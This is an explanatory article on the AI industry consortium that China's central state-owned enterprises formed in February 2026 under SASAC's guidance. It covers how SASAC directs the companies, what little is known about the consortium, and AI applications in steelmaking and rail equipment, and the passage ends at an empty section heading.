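# The AI industry consortium of China's central state-owned enterprises

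## China's central state-owned enterprises and the regulator that directs them

The AI industry consortium of China's central state-owned enterprises brings together state companies, private companies, universities and research institutes that work on artificial intelligence. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported its formation in February 2026. Central state-owned enterprises (central SOEs), the large companies that China's national government owns, formed it under the guidance of the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission of the State Council (SASAC), which acts as their owner for the government. Much less is publicly known about the consortium than about the companies and SASAC. Information about them is relevant because what such a consortium can do depends largely on how SASAC gets companies to act.

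### The companies

A central SOE answers to the national government, unlike the companies owned by China's provinces and cities. *Red and Green?* (Leutert and Zhu, 2026), a study of the executives who run China's state power companies, lists the number of central SOEs under SASAC as 100, based on the commission's July 2025 list. All are non-financial firms, so the count excludes the big state banks.

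Each central enterprise is a pyramid of companies, with a group company at the top and subsidiaries below it. SASAC typically owns the group company outright, and some subsidiaries are listed on stock exchanges. The average group had 408 subsidiaries in 2016. The group company's chairman often chairs the main subsidiaries too, so decisions made at the top reach the firms that run the power stations and mobile networks.

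Central SOEs are strongest in the industries that the rest of the economy depends on, most clearly electricity. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid control most of the country's transmission, and twelve central SOEs together owned half of its wind and solar capacity in 2022. Central SOEs in other such industries include the oil company Sinopec, the telecoms operator China Mobile and the train maker CRRC. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, central SOEs earn over 70% of their revenue in fields that the government classes as vital to the economy or to people's livelihoods. China Securities Journal (2026) reported in March that SASAC aims to concentrate central SOEs further, with as much of their assets as possible and more than 88% of their revenue in 20 of the 97 industries in China's official classification.

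Central SOEs held assets of more than 95 trillion yuan (about $13.7 trillion) at the end of 2025 and made profits of 2.5 trillion yuan that year, according to SASAC data reported in *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026). They spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research and development and employed 1.44 million people in that work, according to *China's SOEs administered by central government expand R&D investment* (Xinhua, 2026). Just over 100 billion yuan of the spending went to basic research. The total was 2.86% of revenue, which implies revenue of roughly 38 trillion yuan.

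Despite their size, the central enterprises earn low returns. Their profits of 2.5 trillion yuan are less than 3% of their 95 trillion yuan in assets. Leutert and Zhu cite a similar return for Chinese state firms in general, 3.0% in mid-2020, compared with 6.7% for private firms. They explain that the government values state firms for other reasons, such as holding down the price of key inputs and investing in technologies it has selected, which now include AI.

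### How SASAC directs them

SASAC was established in 2003, and its role is closer to a shareholder's than a ministry's. The legal basis is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* (2008), in force since May 2009. Under the law, which NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法(修订草案)* (2026) sets beside a draft revision, the owner has the right to receive returns on the state's assets, take part in major decisions and choose managers. Beyond this role, it may not interfere in a company's operations. China's legislature gave the revision a first reading in April 2026. The rewrite is substantial, with 71 articles revised and 32 added, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to Law on State-Owned Assets of Enterprises submitted for first reading* (2026). NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* lists the revision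 as pending, so its new provisions indicate what the government intends but do not yet bind companies.

**Appointments.** The 2003 *Interim regulations on supervision and management*, as translated by China Services Info, charge SASAC with appointing and removing the heads of its companies and with rewarding or punishing them for their results. In practice, SASAC shares the power to appoint with the Communist Party. Leutert and Zhu divide central SOEs into "core" firms, whose heads have the rank of vice-minister, and the rest. The Party's Central Organization Department, together with higher Party bodies, chooses the heads of core firms, and SASAC chooses the others. The core firms include State Grid, Sinopec and China Mobile, one of the central SOEs that have built their own general-purpose AI models. Boards of directors are a weak check because they have no say over senior appointments,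 assessment or pay.

**Performance assessment.** SASAC grades companies every year from A to E, mainly on financial results, and also assesses their heads over a longer term. In strategic sectors it adds criteria that have little to do with the market, such as alignment with national strategy and progress on key state projects. *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组* (Jiang, 2026) lists six main measures for 2026: total profit, cash collected as a share of revenue, return on equity, R&D spending as a share of revenue, labour productivity and the ratio of debt to assets. Research spending therefore counts in a company's favour even though it reduces profit. SASAC also sets indicators tailored to each company, which made up 76% of the assessment for 2025 and 79% of the one for 2025 to 2027 (People's Daily, 2026). These indicators are the obvious place for SASAC to add AI requirements, but the published percentages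 don't show how many of them concern AI.

**Main business and investment.** A central SOE is not free to invest in any industry it chooses. SASAC's *Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Overseas Investment of Central Enterprises* (2017) define a company's main business as what its own plan sets out and SASAC then confirms and publishes; everything else is "non-main". A companion order of the same year, SASAC's *Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Investments Made by Central Enterprises* (2017), covers the companies' investments more generally. The draft revision would write this practice into statute. SASAC would define each company's main business areas in line with national development plans, and would decide the development plans and major investment plans of wholly state-owned companies. Minority stakes would need some relation to the main business and would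 have to go mainly to emerging and future industries, so companies could still take stakes in AI firms.

**Five-year plans.** Central SOEs plan in five-year periods, as China's government does. New planning rules took effect on June 1, 2025, according to Lexis China's *SASAC Issues Administrative Measures for Development Planning of Central Enterprises* (2025). The consultation draft, SASAC's *中央企业发展规划管理办法（征求意见稿）*, sets out the following procedure, though the final text has one more article and may differ in places. SASAC writes an overall plan for central SOEs and then further plans for priority tasks. Each company writes a plan consistent with these, and its board approves it and sends it to SASAC by June 30 of the first year. SASAC reviews the company's goals and direction, consults outside experts and replies in writing, and the company must revise the plan accordingly. Companies whose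 boards hold delegated authority only have to file their plans. The approved plan is used in decisions on budgets, capital support, bond issues and investment, and its main indicators become part of the company's performance assessment. A company that strays from its plan or falls badly behind can expect a warning or a summons to explain itself.

If the final rules kept the June deadline, central SOEs were still drafting their plans for 2026 to 2030 when the consortium appeared, so they could include their roles in it.

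SASAC also has more direct means of control. In 2025 it arranged for 17 entities, in eight groups, to sign agreements consolidating overlapping businesses in fields that included AI. It monitors companies' operations, especially their cash flows, in real time. Every December it sets the agenda for the coming year at a meeting of company heads. *国资委明确2026年央企五大重点任务* (Jiang, 2025) lists the five tasks for 2026, including building up the companies' capacity for independent innovation.

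### What "guidance" means

In public, SASAC mostly uses the language of encouragement. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) describes a meeting on AI that SASAC held on February 10, 2026. SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, called on central SOEs to act as organisers of whole industries, and the commission encouraged them to upgrade open-source communities and help build a "mutually beneficial" industrial community around AI.

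A company that ignored these appeals would not break any law. SASAC does not regulate the AI industry, and it has no owner's rights over private companies or universities. The draft revision would state explicitly that state-asset regulators do not exercise public regulatory functions. But for a central SOE, the appeals come from the body that grades its performance, reviews its plan and, in many cases, chooses its head. An executive who ignores them may get a lower grade.

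Guidance also differs from a subsidy. At the February meeting, SASAC called for more investment in computing power, which the companies would normally pay for from their own budgets. In a January 2026 manufacturing policy, eight government bodies encouraged local governments to give companies "compute vouchers", which are closer to a subsidy. The distinction is not absolute, because a SASAC-approved plan can help a company obtain new state capital.

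The most useful comparison for the consortium is a trade association, which companies join because they expect to gain from it and can leave when they don't. A private AI company in a grouping that SASAC guides is presumably in much the same position, so it can treat a request from SASAC as an invitation. For a central SOE, the same request is close to an instruction, because SASAC would still be its owner if it left the grouping.

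Central SOEs do not always do what SASAC wants. Leutert and Zhu studied how power company executives responded to low-carbon policy. They found champions, who went further than the policy required, and skeptics, who accepted its goals in principle but delayed or even blocked them in favour of fossil fuels. Executives have this discretion partly because they must meet several conflicting targets at once. The evidence comes from energy, not AI, but an executive who has to raise profits and adopt an unproven technology in the same year faces a similar conflict.

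### The policy steps to February 2026

SASAC's own AI programme, the "AI+" special action, came before the national one. It applies to central SOEs and covers applications, computing power, data and models. The programme probably began by early 2024. By late January 2026 SASAC had held a dedicated meeting on it at the start of two consecutive years, presumably 2024 and 2025, because the 2026 meeting did not take place until February.

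In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "opinions" (policy documents that set goals for officials to carry out) on a nationwide initiative called "AI Plus", which is easily confused with SASAC's similarly named programme. The State Council's initiative covers the whole economy, whereas SASAC's programme covers only the companies that SASAC oversees as owner.

In December 2025, the industry ministry (MIIT), six other bodies and SASAC, which owns the central SOEs, drew up a plan to carry out the State Council's policy in manufacturing. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), published on January 7, sets targets for 2027, including 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical application scenarios (business tasks in which companies use AI). It encourages central SOEs and other leading companies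 to experiment first and to offer large-scale settings for trying AI. It also supports the telecoms operators and the technology subsidiaries of central SOEs as suppliers of AI services to other firms, which makes central SOEs both customers and vendors.

At a press conference on January 28, 2026, Pang Xiaogang, a vice-chairman of SASAC, announced that central SOEs would have a dedicated AI plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan period, 2026 to 2030. Under the planning rules, this looks like one of the plans for priority tasks, which companies' own plans must fit. Pang also promised to open up data in fields such as transport, energy and finance, subject to security and compliance. He raised the idea of "AI+" industrial communities, beginning with energy and embodied intelligence, which is AI that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot. Zhong reported in English that the government would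 support central SOEs in establishing these communities, while Jiang's more tentative Chinese account said SASAC would "explore" forming them. Within a few weeks, Xinhua reported that the consortium existed.

### Industrial communities and innovation consortia

SASAC uses two terms for groupings of central SOEs and outside organizations, and English translations tend not to distinguish them clearly. An industrial community (产业共同体) is a loose grouping of firms and institutes around one industry or one shared resource. An innovation consortium (创新联合体) is a SASAC-backed research grouping with a lead enterprise and assigned tasks.

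An industrial community has a broad membership, which can include suppliers, customers and universities that have never worked on a project together. An innovation consortium brings participants together to work on a technical problem, and it can still add members. In 2025, 23 innovation consortia added more than 100 members, and People's Daily described the new members as joining the effort to solve key problems (攻关, a term for concentrated work on a technical bottleneck).

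Pang described industrial communities as a way to widen access to application scenarios and develop flagship projects. This mostly means introducing companies that have a use for AI to companies that can supply it, whereas an innovation consortium is supposed to produce a technology.

Innovation consortia and industrial communities differ most in what they require of members. The lead enterprise in an innovation consortium has a task, and SASAC can ask about the outcome. Neither Zhong nor Jiang mentioned any deadline, quota or required contribution for members of an industrial community. A private company can presumably join one, look for customers and do little else, while SASAC still assesses a central SOE in the same community every year.

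## What was announced in February 2026

Nearly everything publicly known about the consortium comes from three sentences in Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026), a short news report in English. They give its field, the kinds of organization in it and five priority areas. The rest of the article covers SASAC's wider AI policy and the Huanxin Community (焕新社区), an open-source platform for sharing computing power, models and datasets. The platform is easy to confuse with the consortium, but it is separate and about half a year older.

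### The meeting and the report

SASAC held its 2026 meeting on the "AI+" special action on Tuesday, February 10. Zhang Yuzhuo, who then headed the commission, told central SOEs to use the drafting of the 15th Five-Year Plan to identify their strengths in AI. (Cheng Fubo held the post by December, according to National Business Daily's *国务院国资委启动“十五五”中央企业创新联合体升级行动* (2026).) SASAC also wanted them to turn research prototypes into industrial products, to choose uses of AI that suit their main business and are reliable enough to spread, and to plan computing centres together with their electricity supply.

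Xinhua's report on the consortium came out over the next two days, February 11 and 12. China Daily's Asian site published Xinhua's text at 9:54 a.m. on February 12. The state broadcaster CGTN also ran the same text, so these reprints do not independently confirm the report.

Nobody has reported that SASAC launched the consortium at the meeting. Xinhua described the consortium and then mentioned "a recent meeting", but did not connect the two. Ren, whose account of the meeting appeared on February 13, mentioned the call to build an "AI+" industrial community but no new organization.

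Xinhua did not give a founding date either. On January 28, Pang Xiaogang still described "AI+" industrial communities as something for the future. If the consortium came out of that plan, its members formed it within about two weeks, unless they had started preparing earlier. Two weeks is enough time to sign a joint pledge, but very little time to agree on a budget, staff and rules about who owns the results.

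This lighter kind of grouping has a precedent. In April 2025 China Energy Conservation and Environmental Protection Group (CECEP), a central SOE, organised a meeting in Nanjing at which 13 central SOEs signed a pledge to establish a "green and low-carbon data industrial consortium". Officials from SASAC's planning bureau attended, according to CECEP (2025). The February consortium may have started in a similar way, though its membership is broader.

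### The five priority areas

Xinhua listed the priority areas in one sentence without explaining them. They appear below in Xinhua's order, along with what each most likely means for members.

1. Strategic high-value application scenarios. These are business tasks that SASAC has selected as model uses of AI in central SOEs. A grid company, for example, might offer the inspection of live power lines as a task and give AI suppliers access to the site.
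2. High-quality datasets. Members would collect and label data from their operations, agree on common formats and let others train models on the data.
3. Key and core technologies across the industrial chain. In Chinese policy, this phrase usually refers to technologies for which the country does not want to depend on foreign suppliers. Members would work on them at every stage, from components to finished products.
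4. Coordinated development within the broader industry ecosystem. This is the vaguest of the five. It probably means that suppliers, customers and research institutes should fit their plans together, so that a manufacturer develops a product for which a state company already has a use.
5. Links between industry and finance to support the real economy. Members would help companies that develop or use AI to raise money. The "real economy" is the part that produces goods and services, as opposed to financial trading.

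In these areas, central SOEs would have to supply most of the tasks and much of the data, because they own the power lines, mines and factories. Private companies and universities would mainly bring technology. This exchange could suit both sides, but a central SOE takes on some risk when it lets outsiders into a working plant or shares commercially sensitive data. It would want to know the terms first, and Xinhua did not report any.

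The consortium's five areas overlap heavily with what SASAC asked of companies on February 10, with two exceptions. The five areas include links between industry and finance, which Ren's account of the meeting doesn't mention. Ren does report a call for investment in computing power, which was prominent at the meeting but is not one of the five areas, although members could perhaps treat it as a core technology.

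### The name

Xinhua called the grouping an embodied intelligence consortium in its headline and first sentence. MT Newswires, a financial news agency citing Xinhua, called it an AI industry consortium. The two descriptions imply quite different organizations, because an embodied intelligence consortium would deal mostly with robots, which are a small part of what central state-owned enterprises do with AI.

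There are reasons to prefer the broader description, that the consortium covers AI as a whole. None of the five priority areas is specific to robots. Apart from the headline, Xinhua described the consortium's purpose only as accelerating the development of AI, and then discussed computing power and open-source models.

The evidence for the narrower description is somewhat better. In January, Pang named energy and embodied intelligence as the first two fields for "AI+" industrial communities, so SASAC was already planning a grouping for embodied intelligence. Xinhua reported one two weeks later. The omission of computing power from the announcement also supports this description, because a consortium for the whole of SASAC's "AI+" special action would presumably have listed computing power and models by name.

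The five areas also suit robots well, despite their general wording. A robot maker needs workplaces where it can test its machines, recordings of movement and force to train them, better joints and motors, customers, and capital. SASAC may have written a list that would suit an industrial community in any field. MT Newswires' wording looks like a paraphrase of Xinhua's report and is not independent evidence about the name.

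The consortium's exact name remains unknown. A Chinese announcement would settle it, but searches combining 产业共同体 (industrial community) with the Chinese terms for AI, "AI+" and embodied intelligence have not turned one up.

Translators use "consortium" for several kinds of Chinese grouping, so the English word does not identify the original Chinese term. CECEP's English website used "data industrial consortium" for the low-carbon grouping of April 2025. That grouping seems to be one of the four that SASAC now calls data industrial communities (数据产业共同体). *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (陈, 2026) lists their fields as energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance. If Xinhua's translator also used "consortium" for 共同体, the February grouping would be 具身智能产业共同体, an industrial community for embodied intelligence. This is plausible, but no Chinese source confirms it.

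SASAC's figures make it unlikely that the February grouping began as one of the more formal innovation consortia. SASAC had organised 32 of these by December 2026, including nine new ones, according to Science and Technology Daily's *新一批央企创新联合体成立* (2026). The remaining 23 match the number already at work in 2025, so a grouping founded in February 2026 could only be among the nine new ones.

The nine include one for robots. People's Daily Online's *中央企业机器人创新联合体正式组建* (2026) reported in August that more than 100 organizations, led by the arms maker China North Industries Group, had "formally" set it up. The word "formally" allows for an earlier, informal stage, which could have been the February consortium. But People's Daily Online did not mention a predecessor, and the two groupings could just as well exist side by side.

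### What Xinhua did not report

Xinhua did not name any members of the consortium. Near the end of its report, it mentioned three private companies that had recently joined the Huanxin Community: Huawei, the chip designer Moore Threads and the robot maker Unitree Robotics. It did not link any of them to the consortium, though readers could easily assume that Unitree is a member because the consortium is for embodied intelligence. The numbers of computing cards, models and datasets in the same passage also describe the Huanxin platform, not the consortium.

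The platform and the consortium are easy to confuse partly because their members are similar. When the platform opened in July 2025, China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) described it as a project led by the telecoms operator China Mobile that brought together central SOEs and leading private companies. A company can take part in the platform without belonging to the consortium, and presumably vice versa.

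Xinhua did not name a lead enterprise for the consortium. Without one, SASAC has no single company to hold responsible if the work stalls. The consortium's legal form is also unknown. A registered body could sign contracts, hold money and own patents, but a grouping based on a pledge would have to leave that to its members.

The report contained no budget, numerical target or deadline, so outsiders can't tell how much the members have committed or what would count as success.

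For private companies, the most important gap may be the lack of any published rules on intellectual property. If a start-up trains a model on a power company's inspection records, the start-up will want to sell the model to other customers, while the power company may want to own it, use it free of charge or keep it from competitors. They can settle this by contract, but common rules would save each pair of members from negotiating from scratch.

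Chinese officials have thought about these problems in other settings. In June 2026 the industry ministry and SASAC issued a notice on training robots in real workplaces, *关于联合开展2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动的通知* (2026). They asked for an "innovation application consortium" (创新应用联合体) for each workplace task, built around the organization that will use the robots and the company that makes them or provides the service. They encouraged the participants to choose a lead and sign an agreement that sets technical targets, the limits of the task, who owns the intellectual property and how benefits are divided.

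The table compares what is public about the February consortium and the three other kinds of grouping.

| Grouping | Lead | Members | Terms of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium, February 2026 | Not disclosed | Central SOEs, private companies, universities and research institutes, none of them named | Not disclosed |
| Low-carbon data consortium, April 2025 | CECEP | 13 central SOEs signed | Joint pledge |
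| Application consortia for robots, June 2026 notice | Participants choose | Robot users, robot makers or service providers, suppliers, research institutes | Written agreement encouraged, including on intellectual property |
| Robot innovation consortium, August 2026 | China North Industries Group | More than 100 organizations | Not given by People's Daily Online |

The consortium may have a lead or an agreement that Xinhua's brief report left out, and SASAC may have approved documents that it has not published. SASAC has disclosed more about its innovation consortia. When it began a programme to upgrade them on December 2, it said that it would assess their results more strictly and that each would write a plan running to 2030, Xinhua reported. There is no public sign of similar requirements for the February consortium.

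### Who gets credit for later work

SASAC announced a lot of AI work in the months after February, much of it in the consortium's priority areas. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, it released a new version of the Huanxin Community and started a project in which 13 central SOEs pool their research teams to develop software with AI. It also published a second set of strategic high-value scenarios and industry datasets, according to Yicai's *国务院国资委发布2026央企人工智能战略性高价值场景等系列成果* (2026). Yicai's article and Xinhua's July 17 report credited these steps to SASAC and did not mention the consortium.

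The same was true at a government press conference on September 28. Dai Xi, who heads SASAC's planning and development bureau, reviewed what central SOEs had achieved in applications, data, computing power, models and open collaboration, and credited all of it to the "AI+" special action. The fuller account, Beijing News' *国务院国资委答新京报贝壳财经* (2026), mentions embodied intelligence only as the subject of a section of the Huanxin platform.

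According to 陈, Dai said that for 2026 to 2030 SASAC plans to 接续打造"AI+"产业共同体, roughly "continue building 'AI+' industrial communities". Chinese nouns do not normally show number, so Dai could have meant one community that central SOEs will keep developing or a series of them set up one after another.

The consortium seems more likely to be one of several groupings, each with its own field, than a central body for all the AI work of central SOEs. Pang had named two fields to begin with, and SASAC already had four communities for data. The name in Xinhua's headline would also fit this reading.

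Dai mentioned these communities among the measures to get AI into use in the real economy, especially in manufacturing and other industry. Central SOEs are to act as "chain leaders" (链长), companies that organise the suppliers and customers around them, and to bring AI into the core steps of production.

However, Dai did not name the February consortium, so the remarks do not establish that it is one of the "AI+" communities or that it was still active in September. The omission is only weak evidence of inactivity, since Dai was answering one journalist's question and had a large programme to cover. But Dai did credit the four data communities with more than a thousand datasets, and that would have been a natural place to mention any comparable output from the consortium.

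Even a project that matches the priority areas may have nothing to do with the consortium. A central SOE that opens a warehouse to a robot maker, for example, could be acting as a consortium member, following the "AI+" special action or the June notice, or trying to cut its costs. SASAC is behind the consortium, the special action and the notice, and the same companies may well belong to several groupings. Some of the work, such as the Huanxin Community and the low-carbon data pledge, dates from 2025, too early for the consortium to have caused it.

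Better evidence would be a document that names the consortium as a project's organiser, or a contract or funding decision that the members made through it. Press reports of SASAC's announcements between June and December 2026 on robots, scenarios, datasets and innovation consortia contain no such evidence.

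## Application scenarios, from steel furnaces to train factories

Application scenarios come first among the consortium's five priority areas. A scenario (场景) is meant to let companies test a technology along with the infrastructure, business model and rules it needs, according to Economic Daily's *把场景优势转化为创新澎湃动能* (2026). SASAC began publishing model scenarios about six months before the consortium appeared. Press accounts of the cases below credit SASAC or individual companies and do not mention the consortium.

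### How a scenario works

SASAC first selects a task. In August 2025 Li Zhen, then one of its vice-chairmen, gave the criteria as strategic significance, high economic returns and relevance to people's livelihoods, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). Tasks that meet them go into a database of strategic high-value scenarios. A state company then describes the problem to outside firms and research institutes and gives them some access to the site, the equipment and the data. They propose solutions, sometimes in answer to an open call on the Huanxin Community. The company tries the proposals in its own operations and copies whatever works to its other plants. SASAC publicises the successful solutions so that other companies will adopt them too.

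Pang Xiaogang summarized the idea in July 2026, saying that central SOEs supply the scenarios, society supplies the solutions, and cooperation produces the results. Zhu Yanran (2026) reported the remark for the business news outlet Yicai in *涉及AI、算电碳协同，首批央企十大标志性场景发布*.

Unlike in an ordinary purchase, the buyer specifies a problem rather than a product, and suppliers can test their answers on equipment that a start-up could never afford to build. Wang Gang, a deputy general manager of State Grid, said the company uses scenarios both to set problems and to check the answers, according to Science and Technology Daily's *央企首批十大对外开放标志性场景公布* (2026). State Grid does this for software and for hardware such as submarine cables and quantum sensors.

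SASAC's first list did not follow this sequence closely. It showcased largely finished work, and most of the examples that Economic Daily described were systems that state companies had developed themselves. A Sinopec research institute had trained a model to design polyimides, the plastics used in membranes that separate helium from other gases. China Railway Construction Corporation had built software to help plan and run tunnel-boring machines, and had already used it on more than 20 projects. A general invitation to outsiders came almost a year after the list.

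### Counting the scenarios

SASAC and the companies publish several counts of scenarios, and they measure different things.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | August 2025 | First batch of strategic high-value scenarios |
| Not reported | July 2026 | Second batch of strategic high-value scenarios |
| About 100 | September 2026 | Benchmark strategic high-value scenarios, in 20 sectors |
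| More than 800 | July 2026 | All AI scenarios that central SOEs have laid out |
| 10 | July 2026 | Flagship scenarios open to outsiders, not all of them about AI |
| About 100 | Planned in July 2026 | First list of scenarios open to outsiders |

Yicai did not give the size of the second batch. If the 100 benchmarks that Dai Xi announced in September are the two batches combined, the second contained about 60. The benchmarks are separate from the planned list of about 100 open scenarios. A benchmark is a use of AI for others to imitate, whereas an open scenario is a problem on which a company wants outside help.

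The figure of 800 is much looser. The Chinese verb, 布局, means to lay out or position, so the total may include projects that companies have only planned. Companies also seem to count scenarios differently. Baoshan Iron & Steel (Baosteel), the main listed company of the steelmaker China Baowu, put more than 600 AI scenarios into use in two years, 347 of them in 2025, according to its *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the record of an April results briefing for investors. This one subsidiary's count is three quarters of SASAC's total for all central SOEs, so the two are very unlikely to use the same definition. Baosteel's count also covers office work such as auditing and marketing, and its target is 1,000.

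The number of benchmarks therefore reflects SASAC's priorities more than how widely central SOEs use AI, which the individual cases show better.

### Baowu's furnace controller

Dai's main example in September was China Baowu's "AI furnace controller" (AI炉长, literally "AI furnace chief"). It controls batching, steelmaking, tapping and slagging in a converter, a large tilting vessel where oxygen blown into molten iron burns off carbon to make steel.

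Dai did not explain what the system senses or how it makes decisions. Other steelmakers have published more detail about what each step involves in similar systems, though Baowu's design may differ.

In **batching**, the system has to work out how much molten iron, scrap and slag-forming material to put into the converter, based on the temperature and composition of the iron and the grade of steel the customer ordered. This was the first part of the job to be computerised. The American company Jones & Laughlin used a computer model for it in 1959.

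In steelmaking, it is hard to know when to stop blowing oxygen into the converter. Stopping too early leaves too much carbon in the steel, while stopping too late overheats the metal and burns some of the iron. According to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), the converter is too hot to look inside, so for decades plants relied on the intuition of experienced workers.

*基于神经网络与深度学习的转炉智慧炼钢系统开发与应用* (Zhang, Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces some of this intuition at Baotou Steel, a separate company from Baowu despite the similar name. The system combines camera images of the flame at the converter's mouth, analysis of the waste gas and recordings of the sound. Neural networks use these to judge how the blow is going and to predict the final carbon content and temperature. The system then adjusts the oxygen supply and the height of the oxygen lance. Veteran workers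 labelled images of the flame frame by frame to train it, according to Inner Mongolia Daily's *内蒙古首个AI炼钢项目在包钢投用* (2026).

In industrial trials, more than 90% of batches ended with both carbon and temperature on target, and each batch took two minutes less. Missing either target is expensive because the crew has to blow more oxygen or cool the metal before continuing.

During tapping, the converter tilts to pour steel into a ladle on a rail car below. The car has to move as the angle of the stream changes, and the pouring has to stop before the slag, a layer of molten waste on top of the steel, flows out too. *转炉智能出钢系统的研究和应用* describes a system that tracks the car's position, the converter's tilt and the ladle's weight. It also has a camera pointed at the converter's mouth and a separate slag detector. More than 92% of its automatic tappings succeeded, and the slag layer in the ladle was 10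 mm thinner. The system also let workers stay away from a dangerous job.

**Slagging.** The converter finally tips out the slag that remains. The tilt sensor and the camera would presumably serve here as well.

Rizhao Steel also automates converter control, using waste-gas analysis and a probe that it lowers into the melt during the blow, and 95% of its steelmaking process is automated, according to AIST's *Rizhao Steel Selects Primetals Technologies to Implement Advanced Systems*. If Dai's description is accurate, Baowu adds a single AI system for all four steps. Dai did not say how often a human operator still has to step in. Baosteel told investors in April that an "AI main operator" for steelmaking was in use at its Baoshan plant in Shanghai. This may be the same system.

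### What the savings add up to

According to 陈's report of Dai's remarks, the furnace controller brings in 千万元级 a year, or on the order of ten million yuan (about $1.4 million). Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) translated this as "tens of millions of renminbi", which suggests a larger amount. The Chinese phrase could have either meaning. Neither account specifies whether the figure is for one converter, one plant or the whole group.

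Figures from other steelmakers make this amount plausible. Zhang and colleagues reported savings of 1 to 2 yuan per tonne at Baotou Steel. At that rate, a gain of ten million yuan would take 5 to 10 million tonnes of steel a year, about the output of a large steelworks. Nanjing Steel saves more than 40 million yuan a year with a camera-based system that covers four core steelmaking steps, according to Nanjing Daily's *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩* (2026). Baosteel uses a different model to help run blast furnaces, which produce molten iron, and reports savings of 30 million yuan a year for each furnace where it is used.

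These are all the companies' own figures, and they can be hard to reconcile. Inner Mongolia Daily reported that the Baotou system had cut the overall cost of a tonne of steel by 1.5%. If a tonne costs around 3,000 yuan to make, that is a saving of 45 yuan, more than 20 times the saving the company's engineers reported. The newspaper may have meant only the cost of running the converter, excluding the iron and scrap that go into it.

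A rough calculation gives a sense of scale for the benchmarks as a whole. It is an illustration and not an estimate, because SASAC has not published gains for most of them. Suppose that each of 100 scenarios brought in between 10 million and 100 million yuan a year:

- Low case: 100 × 10 million = 1 billion yuan, or 0.04% of the 2.5 trillion yuan in profits that central SOEs made in 2025.
- High case: 100 × 100 million = 10 billion yuan, or 0.4% of those profits.

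Even the high case would be hard to notice in the companies' accounts. The calculation leaves out the cost of building and running the systems, which SASAC has not disclosed either.

It could still understate the value of the scenarios, because some of them were not meant mainly to make money. A better helium membrane would matter to China, which is short of helium, even if Sinopec earned little from it. The range may also be too low for the best industrial uses. Nanjing Steel says AI saves it more than 300 million yuan a year by choosing the mix of ores for its blast furnaces. Raw materials are a steelmaker's largest cost, so a small improvement there can be worth more than a large improvement in how a converter is run.

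The total depends most on how widely each model is copied. A model that saves 30 million yuan on one blast furnace would save 300 million on ten. Baosteel has already moved its model from one furnace to others and plans to take proven systems from Baoshan to its plants at Meishan and Qingshan. But copying is not automatic. Baotou Steel found that general-purpose systems worked poorly with its unusually complex local ore, so it developed its own and tried it first on its oldest and most difficult converter. Its engineers reasoned that a system that worked there would work on the company's other lines.

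All the examples of copying that companies have described are within a single company. A national list of benchmarks should encourage copying between companies, but here SASAC's aims conflict with commercial ones. At the same briefing, Baosteel's managers told investors that the process knowledge behind its silicon steel, built up partly by training on huge amounts of data, was extremely hard for competitors to imitate. A company that sees its models as a barrier against rivals has little reason to share them, and many of Baosteel's rivals are also state-owned.

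TMTPost's *钢铁上市公司AI透视*, a review of listed steel companies, concluded that more of the industry's AI appears in reports than on production lines. Baowu's furnace controller is a stronger case than most because it acts on the core process, but outsiders can't tell how well it works without independent measurements. Baosteel plans to draw up a rating scale for AI in steelmaking, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, which would at least show how much of the work people still do.

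### The Zhuolun rail model

Dai's rail example was Zhuolun (斫轮), an industry model for rail equipment that the train maker CRRC developed with China Telecom, a state telecoms operator that also builds base models. The name means "carving wheels" and comes from an ancient Chinese story about a wheelwright who could not put his skill into words. According to 陈, the model has made CRRC's production lines 15% more flexible.

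A flexible line can switch between products quickly and cheaply. This matters to CRRC because a metro operator typically orders a limited number of trains to its own specifications, so a factory can't run the same design for years as a car plant might. AI could help by rescheduling work when an order changes, or by generating instructions for a new variant.

But flexibility has no standard unit, and Dai did not define one. The 15% could mean any of the following:

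- Switching the line to a new model takes 15% less time, for example 51 hours where it used to take 60.
- The line can handle 15% more variants, for example 23 where it used to handle 20.
- A composite score has risen by 15%, with weights that CRRC chose.

The first would save a predictable amount of working time. The second would have value only if customers ordered the extra variants, and the third could rise without any change a customer or accountant would notice. Dai also left out the starting point, the number of lines and the period. The claim may well be true, but nobody outside CRRC can check it or estimate its monetary value.

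CRRC uses the Zhuolun name for other models too, so their results are easy to mix up. The best documented is Zhuolun Fengchi, which predicts how air flows around a high-speed train. Engineers normally simulate this airflow, which takes days on a supercomputer. CRRC trained Fengchi on more than 20 years of data from its own trains to estimate the airflow directly from a design. Economic Daily reported that this takes 10 seconds on a single GPU, with accuracy comparable to the conventional method.

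Economic Daily also reported a more than 30-fold improvement in "overall efficiency". This figure must cover more than the calculation itself, since going from even one day to 10 seconds is a speed-up of more than 8,000 times. It may cover the whole design process, in which people still have to prepare designs and check results. Even so, Fengchi's time saving is much easier to interpret than the 15%, because the task and the times before and after are stated.

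Accounts of who built the models also vary. Liu Ke'an, a vice-president of CRRC, said the company developed Fengchi with Baidu and other firms, and that the model helped with the design of the CR450, a new generation of high-speed train. In October, Science and Technology Daily's *我国首列具身智能数字地铁列车亮相* (2026) described a Zhuolun model that plans how a new metro train should drive as CRRC's own development. The most likely explanation is that Zhuolun is a family of models with a different partner for each. If so, CRRC is already doing what SASAC wants from scenarios, though its named partners are a state telecoms operator and one of China's largest technology companies.

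### Opening scenarios to outsiders

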